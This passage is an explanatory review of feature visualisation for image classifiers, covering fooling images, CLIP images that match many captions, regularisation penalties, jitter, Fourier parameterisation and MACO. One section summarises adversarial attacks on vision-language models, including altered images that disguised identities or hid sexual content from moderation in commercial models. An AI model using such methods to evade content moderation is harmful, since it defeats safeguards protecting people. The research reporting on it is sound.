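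Features can be readable without being the right ones. When Santurkar and colleagues trained one type of robust classifier to tell horses from zebras, maximising a class score changed the background instead of the animal, because the task was easy enough for the network to solve from the background.

### Why noise can still get high confidence

The adversarial objective includes only images within ε of a training photograph. For images of 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1, random noise typically lies at a distance of at least 112 from any given photograph, so an objective with an ε of 3 does not include it. The objective also has no term that rewards low confidence, since each altered photograph keeps its original label. Any effect on distant images must come from how the network generalises.

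Engstrom and colleagues found effects far beyond ε, but a search that ends at a readable picture does not rule out unreadable ones. *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (2020) reports that adversarial training alone can leave a network highly overconfident about unfamiliar images that contain no features of the class. The paper combines adversarial training with Hein and colleagues' worst-case training for low confidence, and reports that a network trained both ways is confident only when recognisable features are present.

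Nearly all the high-confidence images that Salvatore and colleagues made looked like noise, even for the most resistant networks, which also shows the limits of adversarial training. Santurkar and colleagues may have got readable pictures because their searches started with roughly the right colours and layout, whereas Salvatore and colleagues started from full-strength noise and stopped at 90 per cent confidence, when much of the noise may have remained. Adversarial training therefore improves the direction in which a search moves, but some networks become confident long before the picture is readable.

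### One image that matches many captions

The caption-matching model CLIP learned from a much broader range of images than ImageNet contains. In *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023) found single images that CLIP matches to many unrelated captions more strongly than it matches real pictures.

CLIP turns the image and the caption into two lists of numbers, or vectors, and computes the cosine of the angle between them. The score would be 1 if the vectors pointed in the same direction, but a good match usually scores only about 0.3. For a set of captions c₁ to cₙ, the search maximises

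min(s(x, c₁), s(x, c₂), …, s(x, cₙ)),

where s is the score. Each step thus improves the image's worst match. Maximising the average instead might produce an excellent match for a few captions and poor ones for the rest.

A search starting from random pixels found an unrecognisable image that scored 0.54 or 0.55 on the title of each of ten famous paintings. The paintings scored between 0.27 and 0.33 on their own titles. Another image, optimised for 25 ImageNet classes, scored higher than 99.9 per cent of the real photographs of those classes. It also scored higher than 87 per cent of photographs in the other 975 classes, probably because many of those are related to the 25.

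Freiberger and colleagues trace this to the modality gap. CLIP places images and captions in separate regions, so even a good photograph can't get very close to its caption. If every caption vector of length 1 had a component of 0.6 in one shared direction, an image vector pointing exactly that way would score 0.6 with all of them, twice as much as a typical good match. An optimised image might produce such a vector, although natural photographs don't.

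To test this, they moved the two regions closer together and measured how many real photographs each fooling image still beat.

| Search method | Original model | Old image, adjusted model | New image, adjusted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, from random pixels | 99.9% | 3.2% | 63.2% |
| Evolution, without gradients | 97.9% | 1.3% | 38.6% |
| Gradient, from a photograph | 99.8% | 1.9% | 44.6% |

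The adjustment removed nearly all of the old images' effect but only weakened that of new ones, as with retraining on digits. A separate detector recognised the altered photographs with 99 per cent accuracy, but Freiberger and colleagues did not report searching for images that could also evade it. Two newer models of the same kind, BLIP and SigLIP, were also vulnerable.

These images are a problem mainly for image search, which compares many images with one caption. A classifier has to choose between captions for a single image, so an image that matches all of them equally well won't be classified with high confidence. The noise that Salvatore and colleagues optimised for "a photo of a bedroom" in 2026 is closer to the original fooling images, because it targeted one caption.

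### Vision transformers and vision-language models

Recent image classifiers are still easy to fool, as Gupta and colleagues' searches on a vision transformer showed in 2025.

Much less is known about vision-language models, which take an image and a question as input and reply in words. There appears to be no published test of fooling images on the leading commercial models of 2025 or 2026. Such a test would need a new definition of success, because these models can answer that a picture shows random noise. The interesting cases would be when a model named an object and stayed confident even when told it could say there was none.

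Related experiments show that the confidence of vision-language models is unreliable in other ways. *Know What You do Not Know* (2025) tested GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus on increasingly corrupted photographs and found the models overconfident, though they are now old. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) describes an attack that changes a model's confidence without changing its answer. On four models, the attack made internal measures of confidence worse than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. A system that accepts only confident answers could therefore reject correct answers and accept wrong ones.

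Real photographs with small changes can also mislead commercial models. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used public CLIP models to make such images, which also misled GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.2. Attacks that disguised a person's identity or hid sexual content from moderation succeeded 22 to 100 per cent of the time across six models. Noise optimised on CLIP might transfer in the same way. But unlike an altered photograph, noise has no clear subject to misidentify, so a model could answer that it sees static.

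## Why is the raw result full of noise, and which penalties and transformations help?

Adversarial training makes the pictures readable by changing the network, so a researcher who wants to study a network as it is has to change the search instead. On an ordinary network, plain gradient ascent finds what Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, call "hacks": extreme pixel values, fine repetitive patterns, and copies of one motif with no overall structure. The fine patterns usually dominate. They are high-frequency, meaning that the brightness or colour changes sharply from one pixel to the next. According to *Feature Visualization*, carefully tuning the step size doesn't get rid of them. A long enough search also tends to draw some of what the unit genuinely detects, but underneath the noise.

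### Where the fine patterns come from

Part of the noise comes from convolutional layers whose filters move more than one pixel at a time. Suppose a filter is three pixels wide and moves two pixels at a time (a stride of 2). Its windows cover pixels 1 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 7 and so on, so pixels 3 and 5 each lie in two windows while pixel 4 lies in one. Backpropagation sums each pixel's gradient over the windows that contain it. If every weight is 1 and every window matters equally, the gradient along the row is 1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1 and so on, and gradient ascent adds these stripes to the image at every step.

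In two dimensions the unevenness multiplies, so some pixels lie in four windows and others in one, and the stripes become a checkerboard. Odena, Dumoulin and Olah explain in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (2016) that the overlap is uneven whenever the filter's width is not a multiple of its stride. AlexNet's first layer has filters 11 pixels wide and a stride of 4, so away from the borders a pixel can lie in four, six or nine windows. Networks often learn weights that produce similar patterns even when the overlap is uniform.

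Odena and colleagues believe that the gradient of max pooling causes the less organised noise they saw in DeepDream images. Max pooling shrinks a layer by keeping only the largest activation in each small group of neurons, so the whole gradient goes back through the neuron with that activation and the others in the group get zero.

The gradient is correct in all of these cases. A pixel that lies in four windows can affect the activation more than its neighbour does, and the noisy image does excite the unit. Photographs seldom contain such patterns, so training does little to make a network ignore them. *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2015) describes classifiers as essentially "unspecified" outside the natural images used to train them.

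Olah and colleagues write that they don't fully understand why the patterns form, but they think that strides and pooling are an important part of the explanation and that the patterns are closely related to adversarial examples. The weights that a network learns must matter too, because Engstrom and colleagues' adversarially trained network had the same layout of layers as their ordinary one, yet plain ascent on it produced recognisable features.

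### Adding a penalty

Most remedies replace f(x) with

f(x) − λR(x),

where R(x) is a penalty that is larger for less natural images, and λ sets its strength. The program can follow the gradient of the whole expression. Yosinski and colleagues instead take an ordinary ascent step and then replace the image with a slightly more natural version of itself:

x ← r(x + η∇f(x)).

Here r is an operation such as fading or blurring. This form is more flexible, because r doesn't have to correspond to the gradient of any penalty.

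Four pixels are enough to show why the choice of penalty matters.

| Row of pixels | Sum of squares (L2) | Total variation | Sum of squared differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise: (0, 1, 0, 1) | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Sharp edge: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradual change: (0, ⅓, ⅔, 1) | 1.56 | 1 | 0.33 |

The L2 penalty depends only on the pixel values and not on their order, so it is the same for a noisy row of pixels (0, 1, 0, 1) and a row with a single edge (0, 0, 1, 1). Total variation adds up the sizes of the steps between neighbouring pixels. The noisy row has three steps of 1 and the edge has one, so total variation penalises the noise three times as much. Squaring the steps before adding them also separates noise from edges, but it penalises a sharp edge three times as much as a gradual change between the same two values (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1), so a search with this penalty tends to blur edges.

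### What each penalty removes

The L2 penalty doesn't distinguish noise from edges, so its main use is to limit contrast. Yosinski and colleagues use it to stop a few extreme pixels from dominating the picture, but it also fades strong colours that a photograph might well contain. Mahendran and Vedaldi use a sixth power instead of a square, so doubling a pixel's value multiplies its penalty by 64 rather than 4. This penalises extreme values heavily and ordinary ones very little. They also set a hard limit on brightness, but when they used it alone, many pixels ended up at that limit.

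Total variation entered this field through Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, who used it to reconstruct photographs from a network's internal activations. They later applied it to activation maximisation. For an image with pixel values xᵢ,ⱼ in row i and column j, their penalty is

R(x) = Σ [(xᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ − xᵢ,ⱼ)² + (xᵢ₊₁,ⱼ − xᵢ,ⱼ)²]^(β/2).

With β = 1, this penalty is total variation. It favours flat patches with sharp borders, so it can remove fine texture, such as fur, along with the noise. It also left isolated bright spikes in the reconstructions. The penalty on a bright patch depends on the length of its border, and a single pixel has the shortest border possible, so a large change there adds little to the penalty. With β = 2, the penalty becomes the sum of squared differences. One large step then adds more to the penalty than several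 small ones, which removes the spikes but blurs the edges. Mahendran and Vedaldi accepted this loss of sharpness and made 2 their default.

Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. Suppose a pixel counts for half and each neighbour for a quarter, with the end pixels repeated at the borders. The noise row (0, 1, 0, 1) becomes (0.25, 0.5, 0.5, 0.75), and the edge row (0, 0, 1, 1) becomes (0, 0.25, 0.75, 1). One pass removes the alternation but also softens the edge, and further passes soften it more. During a search, the program blurs the image after every step, or every few steps to save time, so it blurs early detail many times.

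Baust, Ludwig and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Regularization to Visualize Convolutional Neural Networks*, show that blurring the image in this way is equivalent to penalising squared differences, which is Mahendran and Vedaldi's penalty with β = 2. Blurring only the gradient, before adding it to the image, has a different effect because each step's contribution is then blurred only once. When Baust and colleagues optimised images for "king crab", blurring the gradient produced only fine details, while blurring the image produced both coarse and fine structures.

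A bilateral filter is a blur designed to keep edges by averaging each pixel mainly with nearby pixels of similar value. In the edge row, the second and third pixels differ by 1, so the filter hardly mixes them and the edge survives. But in the noise row, every pixel also differs from its neighbours by 1, so the noise survives too. The filter works best on faint noise, and its user has to choose how large a difference counts as an edge. *Feature Visualization* calls it a slight improvement on ordinary blurring.

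Another option is to clip pixels with small values. One experiment in the *Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* repeatedly set the weakest 20 per cent of pixels to zero, the value that represents the average photograph, and the pictures became slightly sparser. Clipping removes faint noise, but also any faint background that the unit responds to. According to Mahendran and Vedaldi, Yosinski and colleagues also clipped pixels that contributed little to the activation.

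Researchers have mostly compared these penalties by eye. Baust and colleagues ran one numerical comparison, though for reconstruction rather than activation maximisation. They reconstructed 1,000 photographs from one network's internal activations and checked whether a second network classified the results correctly. The ranking changed with the first network, so a penalty that works well on one network may not be the best choice for another. For reconstructions from VGG19, total variation got 44.0 per cent correct, against 13.8 per cent for a method that smoothed both the image and the gradient. For reconstructions from DenseNet121, total variation got 5.9 per cent and the other method 10.4.

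### Clearer pictures, lower confidence

Making a picture more natural generally means giving up some activation. Nguyen and colleagues showed this in their 2015 study of fooling images, using three sets of pictures made by maximising AlexNet's class probabilities. They made the first set with only an L2 penalty, and the network's average confidence was 98.6 per cent. For the second, they weakened this penalty but added a slight blur after every step and clipped the weakest pixels. For the third, they used a smaller step size and slightly stronger blurring.

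The smaller steps matter because fading and blurring do not weaken when the ascent step shrinks. For a unit with a constant gradient, halving the step size halves the contrast at which ascent and fading balance. The third set was therefore regularised much more strongly than the others. The *Supplementary Material* reports that many classes in this set never reached 99 per cent confidence, but that some of the pictures were clearer.

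The researchers judged for themselves which pictures were clearer, and they changed several settings at once, so the experiment doesn't show which change helped most. The results also show that the most readable picture need not be the one that activates the network most. With a strong penalty, the picture shows what activates the unit most among smooth images of moderate contrast, but the unit may respond more strongly to noise.

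### Images that survive small shifts

A different approach leaves the image alone and makes the test harder. The search looks for an image that still excites the unit when the program shifts, resizes or rotates it slightly. This is called transformation robustness. In symbols, the program maximises

the average of f(t(x)) over random transformations t.

The optimiser approximates the average over transformations by drawing one at random at each step, applying it to the image, and following the gradient for the transformed version. Over hundreds of steps, the only changes that build up are those that raise the activation under most of the transformations.

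Fine noise scores poorly when a unit's response is averaged over small shifts of the image. Suppose a unit has weights (−1, 1, −1, 1) and takes the first four pixels of the row (0, 1, 0, 1, 0) as input. Its weighted sum is 2. If the row moves by one pixel, the input becomes (1, 0, 1, 0) and the sum is −2, so the average over the two positions is zero. For a unit with weights (−1, −1, 1, 1) and the row (0, 0, 1, 1, 1), which contains a single edge, the sum is also 2, but it only falls to 1 after the shift, so the average is 1.5. Maximising the average therefore favours the edge over the alternating pattern.

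Random shifting, or jitter, also reduces the checkerboards. The pattern of uneven overlap between windows is fixed to the network's grid, so when the image moves, a pixel that lies in four windows at one step may lie in only one at the next. Odena and colleagues found severe artefacts in DeepDream images made with the network in a fixed position, and fewer when they changed its position at every step.

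Later papers credit jitter to Mordvintsev and colleagues' blog post *Inceptionism* (2015), but the post mentions only the need for constraints such as correlation between neighbouring pixels. Mahendran and Vedaldi added jitter to their objective and found that it produced larger and crisper structures in a picture for "tree frog". Nguyen and colleagues agree in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* that jitter makes pictures crisp, but say that odd colours and repeated fragments remain.

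Jitter also seems to help less when the search already smooths the image well. Nguyen and colleagues smoothed the image after each ascent step with 100 rounds of total variation reduction. They got fairly good pictures and saw no improvement from adding jitter. Baust and colleagues also found that jitter combined with optimisation at several scales added little to their smoothing method. Jitter and smoothing may mainly remove the same fine noise, which would explain these results. They can still be useful together. Gaussian blur with jitter worked as well as total variation with jitter, provided the blur became weaker during the search. The early blur encouraged large structures, and the later steps could add sharp detail.

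But transformations can also hide what a unit really responds to. If it responds only to a pattern at one exact angle or size, maximising its average response over many angles and sizes will tend to produce something less specific.

### The 2017 recipe

For *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues ran each search for 2,560 steps with Adam, a form of gradient ascent that adjusts the step size separately for each number it changes. The learning rate was 0.05. At every step, the program transformed the image as follows before passing it to the network:

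1. Pad the image by 16 pixels, to avoid artefacts at the border.
2. Shift it by up to 16 pixels.
3. Multiply its size by 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 or 1.05, chosen at random.
4. Rotate it by a random whole number of degrees between −5 and 5.
5. Shift it again, by up to 8 pixels.
6. Crop off the padding.

An eye or a wheel is still easy for a person to recognise after all of these changes, but the changes are large compared with the spacing of a pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel. A point 100 pixels from the centre moves almost 9 pixels when the image is rotated by 5 degrees, and 5 pixels when its size changes by 5 per cent.

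The published settings include no blurring and no total variation penalty. The searches adjusted the image's Fourier coefficients instead of its pixels, which also reduces fine noise, so the quality of the pictures isn't due to the transformations alone.

The transformations became the default in Lucid, the software library that accompanied the article. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) used these defaults on ImageNet networks to visualise groups of neurons, but with ordinary pixels and only 100 steps. Zhu and Cangelosi were still using such transformations in 2025.

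### Repeated fragments

These methods do little about repeated motifs, the third of Yosinski and colleagues' "hacks". In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues say that hand-made penalties only match the local statistics of photographs, such as how neighbouring pixels are related. A picture for "bell pepper" can have smooth, shiny green skin and still consist of scattered pieces of pepper.

The network may have learned only the pieces of an object and not how they fit together, as Nguyen and colleagues inferred from their fooling images. Or the search may add more pieces because that is easier than arranging the existing ones. We can't tell from the pictures alone which explanation is right.

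In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen and colleagues tried to generate images that showed a single object. Very heavy smoothing often left one blurry object in the middle of the picture, so they started with that and sharpened it in stages. Over three stages of 150 steps each, they reduced the smoothing and the step size while enlarging the canvas from 227 to 327 pixels across. They then took 30 steps that changed only the centre, followed by 10 that could change any part of the image. For "milk can", this produced a single can.

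The method reduced the number of repeated fragments but didn't always leave just one object. ImageNet photographs usually show one object in the middle, and the researchers built that arrangement into the search, so the layout of the picture is poor evidence about the network.

### From no constraint to real photographs

Olah and colleagues place all these methods on a spectrum from the plain search to dataset examples. Penalties on fine detail come after the plain search, followed by random transformations and then learned priors, which are models trained on real images that keep the search close to such images. Stronger constraints risk bringing back misleading correlations, but weaker ones produce pictures that are less connected to how people use the network.

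The order is only a rough guide, because the strength of a constraint matters as well as its type. A very heavy blur can change a picture more than a few small shifts do. The spectrum also doesn't show what each constraint can add to a picture, which is an important difference. A model trained on photographs can add a baseball for a unit that responds to stripes. Total variation can remove a texture or soften an outline, but it can't add a baseball because it contains no information about objects such as baseballs or dogs.

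If a picture made with only smoothing and jitter contains an unexpected object, the object probably comes from the network. Some of Baust and colleagues' pictures for "king crab" included people in the background holding the crab, as people often do in the ImageNet photographs. The smoothing filter contains no information about how people photograph crabs, so the network must have learned this from its training data.

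## How does changing the way the image is represented help?

Most of the pictures in *Feature Visualization* also depended on changing how the program stores the image. The program can adjust any set of numbers from which it can calculate the pixels, rather than adjusting the pixel values directly. These numbers are the image's parameterisation. The calculation must be differentiable so that backpropagation can continue past the pixels to the numbers.

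Changing the parameterisation changes the direction of each step, even when the objective stays the same. Suppose an image has two pixels and the gradient of the activation is (3, 1). With a step size of 0.1, ordinary gradient ascent adds (0.3, 0.1) to the image. Now suppose the program stores two other numbers, s and d, and calculates the pixels as

x₁ = s + 0.1d and x₂ = s − 0.1d.

Raising s brightens both pixels equally, while raising d makes them differ. The slope is 3 + 1 = 4 for s and 0.1 × (3 − 1) = 0.2 for d. One step therefore adds 0.4 to s and 0.02 to d, which adds (0.402, 0.398) to the image. The program can still produce any two-pixel image, but differences between the pixels now grow much more slowly than their shared brightness. In optimisation, this technique is called preconditioning.

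### Images as sums of waves

For a whole image, Olah and colleagues used the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves. Each wave is a pattern of light and dark stripes across the whole image. Its frequency is how many times the pattern repeats, its magnitude is the contrast between the light and dark stripes, and its phase determines where the light stripes fall. Low-frequency waves give the overall layout of light and dark, and high-frequency waves add edges and texture. The inverse transform, written F⁻¹, adds up the waves to recover the pixels.

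For example, the four-pixel row (0, 0, 1, 1) is a uniform grey of 0.5 plus a wave of frequency 1, (−0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The noisy row (0, 1, 0, 1) is the same grey plus a wave of frequency 2, (−0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5).

Neighbouring points in a photograph tend to be alike, so broad waves are strong and fine waves are weak. According to the textbook chapter *Spatial regularities*, a wave's power (its squared magnitude) is roughly inversely proportional to the square of its frequency. A wave of frequency 50 therefore typically has about a fiftieth of the magnitude of a wave of frequency 1.

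### Slowing down fine detail

The program calculates the image as

x = F⁻¹(w ⊙ z),

where z holds the numbers it adjusts, w holds a weight for each frequency, and ⊙ means that each number is multiplied by its weight. Lucent, a version of the 2017 code for the PyTorch software library, makes the weight 1/frequency by default. This cancels out the usual weakness of fine waves, so the z values of a typical photograph are about the same size at every frequency. They are also uncorrelated, as long as neighbouring pixels are related in the same way everywhere in the image. Gradient ascent generally works better on numbers like these than on pixels.

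The weight affects each step twice. Let c = wz be the amount of one wave in the image, and let g be the slope of the activation with respect to c. The slope with respect to z is wg, so a step adds ηwg to z. Multiplying by w again gives the change in the image:

change in c = ηw²g.

With w = 1/frequency, a wave of frequency 10 changes 100 times more slowly than a wave of frequency 1 with the same slope, and a wave of frequency 50 changes 2,500 times more slowly.

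These figures are for plain gradient ascent. The 2017 searches used Adam, which roughly evens out the step sizes in z, so the weight applies only once and frequency 50 changes about 50 times more slowly.

Researchers still use this parameterisation. *A Novel Latent-Class Attack and its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2026) uses it to picture a hidden class that a network has absorbed into one of its known classes. Its version has an adjustable exponent that controls how strongly high frequencies are suppressed. If the weight were 1/frequency² instead of 1/frequency, plain gradient ascent would change frequency 50 over six million times more slowly than frequency 1.

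### Separating the colours

The Fourier transform doesn't remove the correlation between colours. A pixel with a high red value usually has high green and blue values too, because it is bright. Olah and colleagues measured these correlations in the training photographs and used them to define three new colour values that are uncorrelated.

The method, called a Cholesky decomposition, writes the table of colour correlations C as LLᵀ, where L is a triangular table and Lᵀ is L with its rows and columns swapped. The program stores u and calculates the colour as Lu. As with the waves, L affects each step twice, so a gradient g changes the colour by ηCg. Suppose there are only two colours, red and green, each with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Multiplying by C turns a gradient of (1, 1), which brightens both colours, into (1.9, 1.9). It turns a gradient of (1, −1), which makes the pixel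 redder and less green, into (0.1, −0.1). Brightness therefore changes 19 times faster than the contrast between the colours.

### A faster search or a different result?

Neither change rules out any pattern of waves or colours, so the objective has the same peaks as before. But a new parameterisation can still change which peak the search reaches. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (2018) illustrates this with two numbers, x and y, each of which should end up at either 1 or −1. The search maximises

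−(x² − 1)² − (y² − 1)².

If x starts at 0.5 and y at −0.1, small gradient steps lead to x = 1 and y = −1. If we instead write x = a + s and y = b + s, where s is a shared part, the starting point and the peaks stay the same, but the steeper slope for x raises s enough to lift y above zero, and both numbers end at 1. The article uses a shared part like this to keep eyes and other details in the same place as a series of pictures gradually shifts from one neuron to another.

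It is unclear whether the Fourier parameterisation changes the image that optimisation eventually produces or only produces it faster. *Feature Visualization* reports that the parameterisation reduces high-frequency patterns even when all the other regularisers are off, which suggests that the final image is different. But ordinary gradient ascent hasn't converged, since it keeps improving as the number of steps grows exponentially, so its pictures don't show what it would eventually produce.

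Stopping the search early could explain the cleaner pictures, even if changing the representation doesn't change the image the search would eventually reach. Under plain gradient ascent, a wave of frequency 50 needs 2,500 steps to move as far as a wave of frequency 1 moves in one step, if their slopes are equal and constant. A search of a few thousand steps may therefore end before much fine detail has formed. If so, the parameterisation works like a penalty on fine detail that weakens as the search runs longer.

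### Why this fails on deeper networks

The Fourier method worked well on GoogLeNet, but with later networks the pictures were noisy again. Fel, Boissin and colleagues investigated why in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023). They used the method to make ten pictures for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes on a vision transformer, then compared the average magnitudes of the waves in these pictures with those in ImageNet photographs. The generated pictures had much more energy in the high frequencies, an excess the researchers didn't see with older networks such as LeNet and VGG.

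Fel and colleagues suggest that favouring low frequencies stops working when a network is too deep, and that high frequencies eventually get through. This fits the formula, because the weights slow the growth of high frequencies without limiting their final strength. If the slope at frequency 50 were consistently 2,500 times steeper than at frequency 1, plain ascent with these weights would strengthen both waves equally fast. But the transformer differs from VGG in more than depth, so the comparison doesn't show that depth is the cause. They also report that random transformations didn't solve the problem on modern networks, however many they used.

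### MACO: fixing the strength of every wave

Their solution, magnitude constrained optimisation (MACO), sets the strength of every wave in advance and lets the search change only the phases. In symbols,

x = F⁻¹(r e^{iφ}),

where r holds the magnitudes and φ the phases. The program works as follows:

1. Calculate the magnitude of every wave in each ImageNet photograph, and average them to get r. This is only necessary once.
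2. Choose a starting phase for every wave, and build the image from r and φ.
3. Add random noise of up to 0.1 to each pixel value. Then crop the image at random, to about 25 per cent of its size on average, and resize the crop.
4. Run the result through the network, and follow the gradient back to the phases.
5. Change the phases, leave r as it is, and repeat from step 2 using the new phases, for 256 steps in total.

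Because the wave amplitudes r are fixed, the search can shift a fine wave sideways but can't strengthen it, so high-frequency noise can't build up. Fixing r also fixes the sum of the squared pixel values, as Erhan and colleagues' original definition of activation maximisation required. The method therefore needs no penalty, and so no λ to tune.

Changing the phases alone can still change a picture a great deal. If the phases are random, the waves add up to a cloudy texture. Where many waves line up, they form an edge. Fel and colleagues chose to optimise phase on the grounds that people recognise objects mainly by phase rather than magnitude. The evidence may be less one-sided than they imply, since the title of one paper they cite calls rapid scene categorisation "an amplitude-based process" (amplitude is another word for magnitude).

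MACO also produces a transparency map, which fades the parts of the picture that mattered little to the search. Backpropagation calculates the gradients for the pixels on its way to the phases, so the program can save the pixel gradients without extra computation. It averages them over the whole search and makes areas with small gradients transparent. Xplique's *Modern Feature Visualization (MaCo)*, the documentation for a software version of the method, describes the map as a sum of the gradients' absolute values. The software also averages over 32 crops at every step, and by default it shrinks them from 50 to 5 per cent of the image size during the search.

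*Differentiable Image Parameterizations* describes a more elaborate way to get transparency than MACO's map, which only records where the gradients were large. The method stores an opacity for each pixel and optimises it along with the colours. At every step, the program puts the image on a new random background and multiplies the objective by one minus the average opacity. An area stays opaque only if it raises the activation enough to offset this penalty.

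### How MACO compares with the Fourier method

Fel and colleagues compared the two methods on 500 ImageNet classes, using three networks and three measures. The plausibility score measures how far a picture is from photographs of its class in a network's internal activations. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the overall statistics of the pictures with those of photographs. Lower scores are better on both. The third measure is how often other classifiers give the picture the intended label. The table lists the Fourier result first and MACO's second.

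| Network | Plausibility | FID | MobileNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlexiViT (a transformer) | 1,815 / 1,473 | 250 / 231 | 38% / 68% |
| ViT (a transformer) | 1,817 / 1,097 | 258 / 242 | 37% / 48% |
| ResNetV2 (convolutional) | 1,837 / 1,248 | 318 / 313 | 36% / 93% |

MACO was better on every measure, though its FID for ResNetV2 was less than 2 per cent lower. It also did better with all six other classifiers, by 11 to 70 percentage points. This suggests that its pictures contain more features that different networks share.

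But the two methods also used different transformations, so these scores don't isolate the effect of fixing the magnitudes. The Fourier method used ten transformations from the Lucid library, while MACO used only noise and crops. Another experiment on FlexiViT removed parts of each method in turn. Its plausibility scores are on a different scale from those above.

| Method | Plausibility | FID | Logit |
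|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 572 | 211 | 5.1 |
| Without transparency | 618 | 208 | 5.1 |
| Also without crops | 680 | 299 | 8.2 |
| Also without noise | 707 | 325 | 11.7 |
| Fourier | 673 | 259 | 3.2 |
| Fourier without transformations | 736 | 313 | 12.4 |

Within each method, removing the transformations raised the logit but made the pictures less plausible. Nguyen and colleagues had found a similar trade-off with stronger regularisation. However, a higher logit doesn't always come with less plausible pictures, since the full MACO method does better than the full Fourier method on both measures.

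The table also shows that fixing the magnitudes does little without transformations. When neither method uses them, fixing the magnitudes gives a slightly better plausibility score than the Fourier method and a slightly worse FID. Most of MACO's advantage appears only when the program adds crops and noise.

Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, ran a separate comparison on five networks while developing a rival method, this time using the same transformations for both methods. CLIP recognised MACO's pictures more easily on all five networks, and four of the networks themselves classified MACO's pictures correctly more often. MACO had the better FID score on only two of the five.

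Neither method did well in absolute terms. CLIP named the right class for 4 to 18 per cent of MACO's pictures and 2 to 10 per cent of the Fourier ones, compared with 65 to 71 per cent of real photographs. Even the networks used to make MACO's pictures gave them the intended label only 9 to 66 per cent of the time, although the search had raised the logit for that class. Görgün and colleagues think that irrelevant features in the pictures mislead the networks. These results are much worse than one would expect from Fel and colleagues' transfer scores. The two groups used different networks and picture sizes, but the cause of the gap is unclear.

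### Adding up several resolutions

Another way to favour broad structure is to store an image as a stack of smaller images. Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, use sizes from 1 by 1 to 224 by 224 pixels. The program enlarges them all to full size, adds them up, and squeezes the total into the valid range:

x = ½ + ½ tanh(Σ enlarge(Pᵣ)),

where Pᵣ is the image that is r pixels wide. The search adjusts all the sizes at once.

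A row of four pixels shows why storing an image at several resolutions suppresses noise. Suppose the program skips the tanh step and stores the row as the sum of three rows, with one, two and four numbers. It repeats the numbers in the shorter rows to fill four pixels. The slope for each stored number is the sum of the slopes for the pixels it covers, so opposite slopes cancel out when a number covers more than one pixel.

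| Gradient for the four pixels | Size of step from the 1-, 2- and 4-number rows | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform: (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 + 2 + 1 | 7 |
| Edge: (−1, −1, 1, 1) | 0 + 2 + 1 | 3 |
| Noise: (−1, 1, −1, 1) | 0 + 0 + 1 | 1 |

With ordinary pixels, the step would be 1 in all three cases. The stack therefore has much the same effect as the Fourier weights. It doesn't rule out noise either, because the full-size layer can still hold any pattern.

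Fort and Whitaker used the method to find images that CLIP matches to a caption. Each search took 100 steps, with random shifts of up to 56 pixels and added noise. The method produced recognisable scenes for captions such as "a photo of a volcanic eruption in Iceland". Adjusting pixels directly produced noise. Adding random changes and averaging over several CLIP models gave the picture some structure, but it became coherent only with the stack of resolutions. In the finished images, power fell roughly with the square of the spatial frequency, as it does in photographs, although nothing in the method required this.

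Salvatore and colleagues found only noise when they searched for images that match a caption in CLIP. Readable images with high scores also exist, and the way the image is represented strongly affects which kind a search finds. Fort and Whitaker show this with example pictures rather than scores, and say they have no complete theory of why their representation works so well. Some CLIP models gave particularly poor results for no obvious reason.

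A program can instead start with a small image and enlarge it as it works. *Hypersolid* (2026) reconstructs photographs from a network's output this way, starting at 28 by 28 pixels and increasing the size in stages to 224 by 224. The first canvas is too small to hold fine noise, but the later ones can hold it, so the method also uses total variation regularisation, random shifts and occasional blurring.

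### What a parameterisation can hide

The Fourier weights and the stack of resolutions allow any pattern, but a search of limited length may miss fine texture that a unit responds to. For instance, the search might produce a picture of broad folds with little weave for a unit that detects woven cloth.

Fort and Whitaker's search captions usually included the phrase "Optical Character Recognition" with a negative weight, to keep the main caption from being spelled out in the picture. This makes better pictures, but it also hides the fact that written words are evidently one of the things that raise CLIP's score.

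Other parameterisations do limit which images can be produced. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* uses gradient ascent to adjust the weights of a CPPN, the type of network behind many of the 2015 fooling images. Neighbouring pixels then have to be somewhat similar in colour, and a shallow CPPN can't draw very fine detail. The pictures look like light paintings. But the 2015 fooling images showed that a smooth image doesn't always contain a recognisable object.

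MACO can only produce images whose waves have the average magnitudes. A picture filled with identical stripes has nearly all its energy in one wave, so MACO can't draw it, even for a unit that responds most strongly to those stripes. Individual photographs also differ from the average; a clear sky, for example, has less fine detail than a lawn. *Feature Accentuation* (2024), which starts from a photograph and exaggerates what a unit responds to in it, adapts MACO to use that photograph's magnitudes instead of the average. It found that both MACO and the Fourier method made meaningful changes to the photographs, and used the Fourier method for the rest of its experiments.

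Fel and colleagues acknowledge that a picture may have to depart from the natural spectrum to reveal some of what a network has learned, including misleading features. In their own work, for example, the Fourier pictures showed that the vision transformer responds strongly to high frequencies. MACO's pictures can't show this, because they contain the same amount of fine detail for every network.

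## What do models and statistics of real images add, and what do they hide?

A model trained on photographs can turn scattered pieces of pepper into a whole pepper, but it can also add things that the unit under study doesn't respond to.

### Searching through an image generator

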